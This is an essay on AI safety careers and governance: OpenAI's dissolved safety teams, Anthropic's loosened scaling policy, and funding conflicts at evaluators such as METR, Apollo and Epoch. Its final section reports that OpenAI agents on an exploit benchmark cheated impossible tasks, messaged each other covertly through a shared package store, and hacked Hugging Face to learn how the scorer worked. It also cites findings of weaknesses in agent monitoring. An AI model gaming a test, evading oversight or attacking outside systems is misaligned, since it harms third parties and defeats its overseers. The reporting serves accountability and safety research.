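80,000 Hours finds the replaceability argument, that "someone else would do it", weak. A company usually offers a job to the candidate it expects to do best, so the runner-up would probably do harmful work less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case another recruit increases the total work done. Safety teams may be different, since *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* describes far more applicants than places. If so, the argument is more accurate for safety jobs than for jobs building more powerful models, where people most need it as a justification. For safety jobs, it mainly reduces the good that a new recruit can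 claim.

### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

All of this assumes that the job stays the same after the researcher accepts it. At OpenAI it often has not.

- Superalignment worked on how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In spring 2024 several senior members resigned, complaining of a lack of support and reportedly without having received what OpenAI had promised, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

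- AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for human-level AI, was the next to go, according to the Italian news agency report Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

- Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making AI benefit everyone. OpenAI created it in September 2024 and broke it up in early 2026, moving its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports. (The columnist's partner works at Anthropic, which the column discloses.)

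- Preparedness tracked dangerous capabilities in new models and checked that safeguards kept up with them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July.

OpenAI denies the last report. A spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had reported that specialists were spread across existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that this arrangement is not in dispute, so the disagreement is largely about whether to call the result a team.

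The reorganisation came soon after another one. In July OpenAI's previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company put one executive in charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Someone in charge of both can make researchers take safety seriously, but also has to meet research deadlines, which safety work may make harder.

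A company that breaks up a team may still be doing the team's work. Specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems earlier than a central office would, and TNW points out that many security organisations have reorganised in this way. In early August OpenAI slowed down its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached the level the company calls critical. Somebody at OpenAI could still make that decision, although the company has not said who did.

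These changes matter to someone considering a job offer, whatever the reasons for them. Researchers joined OpenAI's Superalignment team relying on a promise of computing power that the company reportedly did not keep. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness at OpenAI and had moved to another job there by August. An applicant should assume that the team, the manager and the budget may all change within a year or two, and should ask whether the job would still be worth doing if they did.

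### The resignations of 2026

Safety staff left other companies too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it is to act on one's values, and that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. He did not cite a particular decision, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic gave in to that pressure on anything important. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, also resigned in 2026.

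Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same month as Sharma and gave a more specific reason, the company's move to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what it knew. Her case is good evidence that commercial pressure changed the product against the wishes of at least one researcher. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, the usual reason for taking a safety job.

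Protest resignations are more visible than what employees achieve by staying. Employees who quit can publish a letter, while those who persuade a manager to fix a dangerous fault usually have to keep it confidential, and the accidents they prevent don't make the news. The number of protest resignations therefore cannot show that staying is pointless.

The same secrecy hides failures. Some employees lose an argument and stay for the money, and others gradually stop arguing because they have come to agree with their colleagues. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company with few resignations has listened to its safety staff or worn them down.

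80,000 Hours suggests judging a company by what it spends and gives up rather than by what its employees say, since most of them believe in the company. Applicants can do this in the interview by asking how much computing power the safety team was promised last year, how much it received, and when the company last delayed a release.

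## Responsible scaling policies: safety rules drafted with companies

Responsible scaling policies put a company's safety promises in a public document, with enough detail for outsiders to notice if the company breaks them. By contrast, outsiders had no good way to check whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR, developed the idea of these policies in 2023 with help from Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its policy, to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

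### How a policy works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says a company should settle five things in advance: which dangerous capabilities it cannot yet handle, what protections it would need, which tests would give early warning, how it will respond if the danger arrives before the protections do, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its word. Anthropic (2023) turned this list into a procedure.

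1. Name a danger. Anthropic's main one was a model that would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. It started with biological weapons.

2. Choose the safeguards. Before training such a model further, Anthropic would make it hard for criminals to steal and expensive for governments to steal. Before releasing it, experts would spend dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help out of it, and would have to fail.

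3. Test repeatedly. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) and every three months.

4. Act on the result. If the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If not, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If it was already past that level, Anthropic would lock the model away and consider deleting it.

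A model can become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic aimed to detect warning signs while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose the warning signs appear at 100 units of compute and the danger at 600. A test at 99 units would miss them, but the next test, at four times that compute (396 units), would detect them in time. In practice, nobody could measure the margin this precisely. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and replaced the figure with a more general requirement.

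In the February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold that has mattered most so far is AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, include programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones, rewards for people who find ways around the screening, and tighter security against theft.

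*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts that Anthropic first switched on ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, after tests suggested the model might help novices build bioweapons. The company could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, and it took the precaution without proof that the risk was high.

### From a nonprofit's proposal to law

METR wanted a policy that people could support even if they disagreed about the danger. Someone who wanted AI development to stop could welcome a promise to stop when tests found a dangerous capability, and someone who thought the worry premature could accept continuing until then. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient but saw them as practice for regulation, because companies could try out tests and safeguards quickly, and regulators could later copy what worked and hire the people who had done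 it. METR made this point more explicit a month after publication because readers worried that people would mistake the policies for a substitute for regulation.

METR, a nonprofit, helped write safety rules for Anthropic, whose models it also tested. Anthropic credited METR with originating the framework and took its advice on both the policy and the tests of whether a model could act on its own. The two had already worked together to test a model similar to Claude 2.

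The policies divided the AI safety community from the start. *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* records objections that the policies would reduce pressure for regulation and leave the burden of proof on people worried about safety. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended them as "pauses done right".

OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says its own policy encouraged both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes one way Anthropic influences other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but the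 timing of the two frameworks fits it.

Governments then asked for similar promises from the rest of the industry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to publish safety frameworks by early 2025 and to define the risks they would find intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such a framework in early 2026, including Anthropic. By their count, at least four of the Seoul signatories still had none.

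Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, whose code of practice spells out its rules. All three call for frontier developers to write a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. These laws are the best evidence for METR's original plan.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had already been loosening its policy before 2026, as the changelog in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows. In October 2024 it extended the three-month limit between tests to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the next level of danger before training models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first needed the ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave a reason each time, and a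 rushed test may well be worse than a late one, but all three changes reduced what the company had to do.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

| Danger | Anthropic's policy before the rewrite | What Anthropic now promises alone | What it recommends for the industry |
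|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs making chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that such people are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| State-backed hackers stealing a model | A higher security standard, ASL-4, which it never clearly defined | ASL-3 security, plus research into much stronger protection | Security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND |
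| AI that automates AI research | A case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Work towards published safety goals, once a model can double the speed of AI progress | A strong argument that outsiders, employees and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |

The promise to pause changed most. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models, and to managing its finances so that it could afford to. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. In the second version, in 2024, it widened the exception and said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without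 equivalent protection.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead.

- All the competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then match their level of safety before it continues.

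Neither situation includes a close race with a careless competitor, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. By July it had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which it was already free to do. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul.

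Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal in October 2026, about three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its bioweapon safeguards. Williams and Freund consider the risk reports a real improvement, because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

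### Karnofsky's reasons and his critics

Karnofsky had helped METR pitch these policies to companies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. His wife's shares gave his family a large financial interest in the company whose rules he was loosening.

Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He thinks the policies partly achieved the first goal. To stop people from tricking Claude into helping with weapons, Anthropic needed busy teams across the company to change its products, handle customer complaints and work with the partners that sell its models. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something like the policy.

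His first objection to the old policy is that it is hard to tell when a model has become dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, a large randomised trial and much other work had still not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused alone on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. The next levels would also have required protection against state-backed hackers, possibly within two years, and he saw no way to do this in time without halting development, perhaps for years.

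This gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could lead to enormous losses. It is Karnofsky's most persuasive argument for changing the policy, but also a strong one against letting companies police themselves. If the prospect of such losses can distort a company's judgement of danger, somebody else should make that judgement.

The rewrite did little about that. It required Anthropic to get an outside review only when a model could double the speed of AI progress and the published risk report left out important information, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. In April the company improved on this by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request reviews at other times and approve the reviewers.

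Much of the anger was about how Anthropic had described the old policy. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but said he had seen few specifics about who promised what. The 2023 text supports the critics. Anthropic reserved the right to revise it, but a reader of "we commit to pause" would reasonably have expected more than a statement of current intentions.

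Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but then warmed to it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they think Anthropic could have committed to less demanding measures, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

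### The same clause at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies had already begun to make their safeguards depend on what their competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change. When Google DeepMind revised its framework two months earlier, it noted that one company's security measures achieve much less if the rest of the field does not adopt them. By early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

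METR had proposed an escape clause of this kind in 2023, but a company that used it would have had to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's risk reports come fairly close to this requirement, because the company has promised to acknowledge in them when its models pose significant risks. But a scheduled report attracts less attention than an emergency announcement would.

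### What became law and what did not

METR and Anthropic created a standard that lawmakers could adopt. Lawmakers had working examples to build on and companies that had already accepted the idea, though they might have asked companies for written safety plans anyway. Unlike Anthropic's own policy, which the company has rewritten, SB 53 is a law that it cannot repeal.

But the laws cover less than the policies once promised. Anthropic meets its legal duties with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its responsible scaling policy voluntary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that this amounts to one submission for the law and another "for real". Anthropic's more ambitious promises are therefore in the document it can change by itself. By Anthropic's own account, discussion of AI safety in Washington had made little progress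 by February 2026.

By working on company policies, the AI safety community also gave up other work it could have done. One critic in the comments on Karnofsky's post guessed that about 60% of the community's talent and funding had gone into plans that relied on testing models and getting companies to make conditional promises. The critic would have preferred a campaign for direct limits on the computing power used to train models. Other commenters thought the estimate was too high, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political appetite for such limits. If he is right, the community lost little by choosing company policies, although a campaign might have created some appetite.

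The second conclusion, that companies abandon voluntary rules when they become too burdensome, fits most of this history. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had already built at a reasonable cost, and dropped the promises that might have stopped it from competing. But companies have since slowed down even when doing so put them at some disadvantage, as OpenAI did with its next model in August 2026.

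Anthropic followed in November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. It put off training its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. He said no safety incident had prompted the decision. The policy did not require the pause either, so outsiders could not have predicted it and cannot insist on a longer one.

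Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next. In his outline for a federal law, its chief executive, Amodei, suggests requiring all companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, which is at least four times as long.

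## Who pays for testing: METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI

Anthropic had a financial reason not to admit that a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, and its competitors have similar reasons. A third-party evaluator could make that judgement instead, but it would need access to models before their release, which only the company can grant, and money to pay researchers whom the companies also want to hire.

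Three organisations have dealt with this problem differently. METR refuses the companies' money but uses their models for free. Apollo Research asks companies for a market-rate fee. Epoch AI took OpenAI's money to build a mathematics test, under a contract that barred it from publicly naming OpenAI without permission.

### METR takes donations but no fees

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its listed supporters include individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In all of 2024, METR received $13.6 million, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers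 are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR has grown quickly without AI companies' money, but it is less clear that philanthropists could support dozens of evaluators on this scale.

NPR reports that METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, which it uses to balance the skills it needs against possible bias. Under the policy, METR tries to remove conflicts and, where it can't, discloses them in its assessments of companies.

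METR has also become stricter about donations from people who work at AI companies. In 2025 it was open to them as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that METR refused money from company executives and from anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. METR said it had usually been much stricter than this in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

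METR's current rule, stated in *Why donate?*, bars donations that frontier company employees make or direct. Without the ban on directed donations, an employee could ask a charitable fund to make the gift. The old limit was weak because an evaluator that gets 40% of its income from a company's staff has a strong reason to avoid upsetting them, even if no executive is among the donors. The new rule is becoming more expensive to keep, since Anthropic's staff have pledged to give away large fortunes and safety nonprofits are obvious recipients.

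METR still accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. It uses them for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew them, much of METR's work would cost more, and no donation could replace access to an unreleased model. METR has disclosed that free use of models and its work on unreleased ones "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

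METR also has personal ties to AI companies. It disclosed in one evaluation that some of the people directly involved had close personal relationships with company staff, and that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some employees of AI companies. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), an article about criticism of METR's independence, notes that its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

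Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. That is a good defence of hiring former company researchers, but a weaker one of sharing a building with current ones, because METR could move to other offices.

Donors can bias an evaluator too. Several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, and people who donate because they fear advanced AI may prefer alarming results. But METR has many donors and only a few frontier companies to study, so disappointing one donor would harm it less than disappointing one company.

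### What METR gives up for access

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, with no formal agreement that its findings would affect their release. It could not train GPT-4 further on particular tasks, which might have brought out more dangerous abilities, and it did not see the final version. When people called this work an audit, METR corrected them in a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Another post that year, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, disputed the common belief that METR had continuing access to models before their release.

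METR has since become much closer to the companies. Its list of updates from October 2025 to November 2026 includes seven tests or reviews of Anthropic's models and safety work, and three of OpenAI's.

Under the confidentiality rules METR described in February 2026, its staff must base any comment about a company on public information alone. Outside official communication, they should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. They call unreleased models by code names like "playful-panda" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made them. These precautions make sense because a careless remark could reveal a company's secrets, but they also limit what some of the best-informed outsiders can say about unreleased models.

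METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the best evidence that access works as compensation for testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

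METR agreed to these terms with the four companies:

- A company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of any confidential information about itself.

- Each company could remove or anonymise confidential information about itself. METR mentioned a removal explicitly only if it judged that the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

- The companies saw a draft one week before publication, but they had no right to approve the report.

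The last term was progress, because METR had previously needed companies to approve some of its evaluation reports. But the right to leave quietly was a large concession. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because it disliked what METR was finding, the report would have covered four companies without mentioning the fifth. The companies with the most to hide had the most reason to use this right. Each company could also use the possibility of leaving to pressure METR without mentioning it, since METR knew that a departure would make its report less complete.

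METR also made concessions at its own discretion. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. When a company removed material, METR objected only if the removal seemed fairly important. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explained that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies.

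Any careful author leaves out weak claims. Avoiding comparisons between companies harms the public more, because a finding about the whole industry does not show which companies are careless, so customers and regulators cannot reward the careful ones.

METR deserves credit for publishing all this about itself, and it stands by its conclusions. It has also published criticism of the companies it depends on. One of its employees found new weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents in March 2026, and in a joint exercise that October, METR and Redwood Research found several in OpenAI's. An evaluator can therefore need a company's goodwill and still report faults. But a company can fix a fault and thank the evaluator for finding it. It would probably find it much harder to forgive an evaluator for reporting that it should not have released its most profitable model.

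### Apollo Research asks for a fee

Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive people, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that AI evaluation should be modelled on larger, well-established industries and that evaluators deserve fair pay. It therefore generally asks the organisations that commission its work to pay a fair market price. It sees this as a temporary arrangement until the field is mature enough for other ways of paying to look promising.

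Evaluators have good reasons beyond fairness to charge fees. If philanthropists pay for every test, they subsidise some of the world's richest companies with money that could support research nobody else will fund. An evaluator that charges can also expand as demand grows, and readers can understand a fee more easily than free tokens of unknown value.

Apollo has published four rules to limit the conflict of interest that fees create.

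1. It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.

2. It accepts no separate grants or investments from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

3. Anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it.

4. It refuses work that would result in a misrepresentation of its research.

Apollo's third rule is clearer than METR's practice of weighing skills against bias, but it covers only financial interests. It would exclude a researcher who owned shares in OpenAI from an evaluation of the company, but not one whose closest friend worked there. METR's disclosures include such friendships.

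The first two rules stop a company from buying a good result with a bonus or a generous separate grant. None of the four rules addresses the company's power to hire a different tester next time. This is a serious gap, because frontier companies release new models every few months and there are few other customers for this kind of test.

### How a fixed fee can soften a report

Suppose an evaluator charges a company $300,000 to test a model, whatever it finds, and keeps $100,000 after costs. It discovers a serious weakness, which it can describe bluntly or mildly. The company will need six more tests over the next two years. The evaluator guesses that it has a 90% chance of getting all six after a mild report and a 50% chance after a blunt one. (All these numbers are invented.)

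| | Blunt report | Mild report |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on this test | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of getting the next six tests | 50% | 90% |
| Expected profit on those tests | $300,000 | $540,000 |
| Expected number of future models it can examine | 3 | 5.4 |

The evaluator earns the same from this test whatever its report says, so it would comply with Apollo's first rule. But a blunt report would cost it $240,000 in expected future profit, more than twice what it makes on the test.

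The last row also applies to METR. An evaluator that charges nothing would lose no profit by being blunt, but with the same odds it could expect to examine 2.4 fewer of the company's next six models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, likewise told CNBC that independence takes more than refusing payment, because an auditor may still suffer for an unfavourable report.

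This incentive can influence an evaluator's report without anyone lying. An evaluator might call a failure "concerning" when "severe" would be more accurate, mention it only deep in the report, or decide that one more experiment is needed to be sure. Each choice may look like ordinary caution, even to the person who makes it.

Concern for its reputation gives the evaluator a reason not to write a mild report. If a scandal over such a report would lose it $1 million of other business, the mild version stops being more profitable once the chance of a scandal rises above 24%. An evaluator that sells mainly to insurers or governments might face a chance that high. One that depends on three or four AI companies takes less of a risk by being too mild, especially if the evidence that would expose it is confidential.

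Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, are a real example. For many years investors paid for the ratings. Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and its competitor Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, published in 2012, Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. Once both charged them, the difference disappeared. Standard & Poor's ratings rose mainly for bonds that were likely to earn it larger fees or had weaker credit, where one would expect the conflict of interest to be greatest.

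The comparison has limits. A rating agency sells a simple grade, while METR and Apollo often publish long reports that readers can examine. But investors eventually find out which borrowers failed to repay. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is small, there may be no accident for years, and the evaluator will seem to have been right.

### OpenAI's money and Epoch AI's mathematics test

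Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing models) made up of very hard, unpublished mathematics. Secrecy matters because a model that has already seen the answers can score well without being good at mathematics. The public learned only gradually who had paid for FrontierMath and who could see it.

- Before November 2024, Epoch approached several possible funders. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark.

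- In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath without mentioning OpenAI. It had asked for permission to do so, which it needed under the contract, but did not yet have it.

- On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which it said had solved 25.2% of the problems. The previous best score was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch, which now had permission, added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain what OpenAI could see.

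- In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had known nothing about the connection. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted the mistake in a reply, and Epoch later published the terms on ownership and access.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI owned all 300 problems. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back for its own checks. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI could therefore practise on most of a test that its competitors could not see.

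Contributors had good reason to expect something else, because they had signed confidentiality agreements and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or work on them in common online tools, in case the questions leaked. Many assumed that only Epoch would hold the problems and run the test. Epoch had told some contributors, but not systematically, that an AI company was paying, and it never named the company.

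Epoch's two explanations of its silence do not quite match. Besiroglu wrote that the contract specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later stated that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it needed permission only to name OpenAI publicly. If the later account is right, Epoch could have told every mathematician this from the beginning and failed to. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal.

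OpenAI had access to the problems and had promised not to train its models on them, but only verbally. One reader urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. A contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it.

The promise also did not cover using the problems to choose between training methods. A company can try several methods on small models, score each model on the benchmark and keep the method that scores best. It never trains on the problems, but they still help it build more capable AI. One reader called this a betrayal of trust and thought that some contributors had probably believed they were helping to warn the world about dangerous abilities, when their work would mostly bring those abilities closer. Another reader guessed that the benefit of better public information about AI progress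 outweighed any speed-up the benchmark caused. That is a reasonable view of the benchmark, but it does not excuse hiding the arrangement from the people who wrote the problems.

Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished preparing the held-back problems and tested the model on them. The critic Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific perspective. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and measured about 10%. The lower score shows why people wanted an independent result before they believed the first one. It does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released version differed from the one OpenAI tested in December and Epoch used a larger set of problems.

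Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to announce both publicly, but it did not promise to stop taking industry money. OpenAI had already commissioned another set of even harder problems, and in March 2026 Transformer reported that Epoch accepts funding from large AI companies. When readers asked about another benchmark in development, an Epoch employee guessed that Epoch would keep it entirely private if it could, but would not commit Epoch to doing so.

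The affair arose from the contract's terms on ownership and secrecy, so a rule about fees would not have prevented it. OpenAI paid for problems, and nothing suggests that the payment depended on how well its model did on them. An evaluator that wants to avoid a repeat should keep ownership of its tests, or at least refuse any contract that stops it from naming the sponsor.

### Disclosure, pooled funding and guaranteed access

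Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted a standard called AEF-1. METR staff helped to write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The standard includes a list of questions about conflicts of interest and test conditions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, used it to disclose how little time it had with OpenAI's Astra model. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio, which had already narrowed its plans, got four.

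The disclosure was useful because readers now know to treat SecureBio's results with caution, but it did not get SecureBio any more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He said this would change only with a law that required outside evaluations and set how extensive they should be.

Anthropic has said that a pool or governments should fund evaluators in the long term. This would help most if somebody other than the company also chose the evaluator. In the worked example, the evaluator would then be as likely to get the next six tests after a blunt report as after a mild one, so it would have no financial reason to soften its wording. Licensing evaluators would help less if companies could still choose the most lenient one.

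Pooled funding would change little for METR, which already has independent funding. METR offered to let companies withdraw quietly because it needed their cooperation, and it would still need that cooperation if a government funded it entirely. An evaluator in METR's position needs a legal right to see a company's models, even after publishing something the company hated.

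## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents hacked another business in July. No law required them to, and both companies kept a good deal of control over what the evaluators could see and publish.

### The Hugging Face hack

In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

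The agents found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a simpler way to cheat that produced the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the simpler method would have worked.

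The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it had not intended to turn into a product. Most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June. In that test, which was of the older kind, METR used the model remotely under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the time. Even a perfect test of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered the research model, which did most of the damage. This is the best argument for letting evaluators see what happens inside a company before it has a product to release.

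### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to let three people investigate on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR as a contractor. METR took no payment, as its rules require, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

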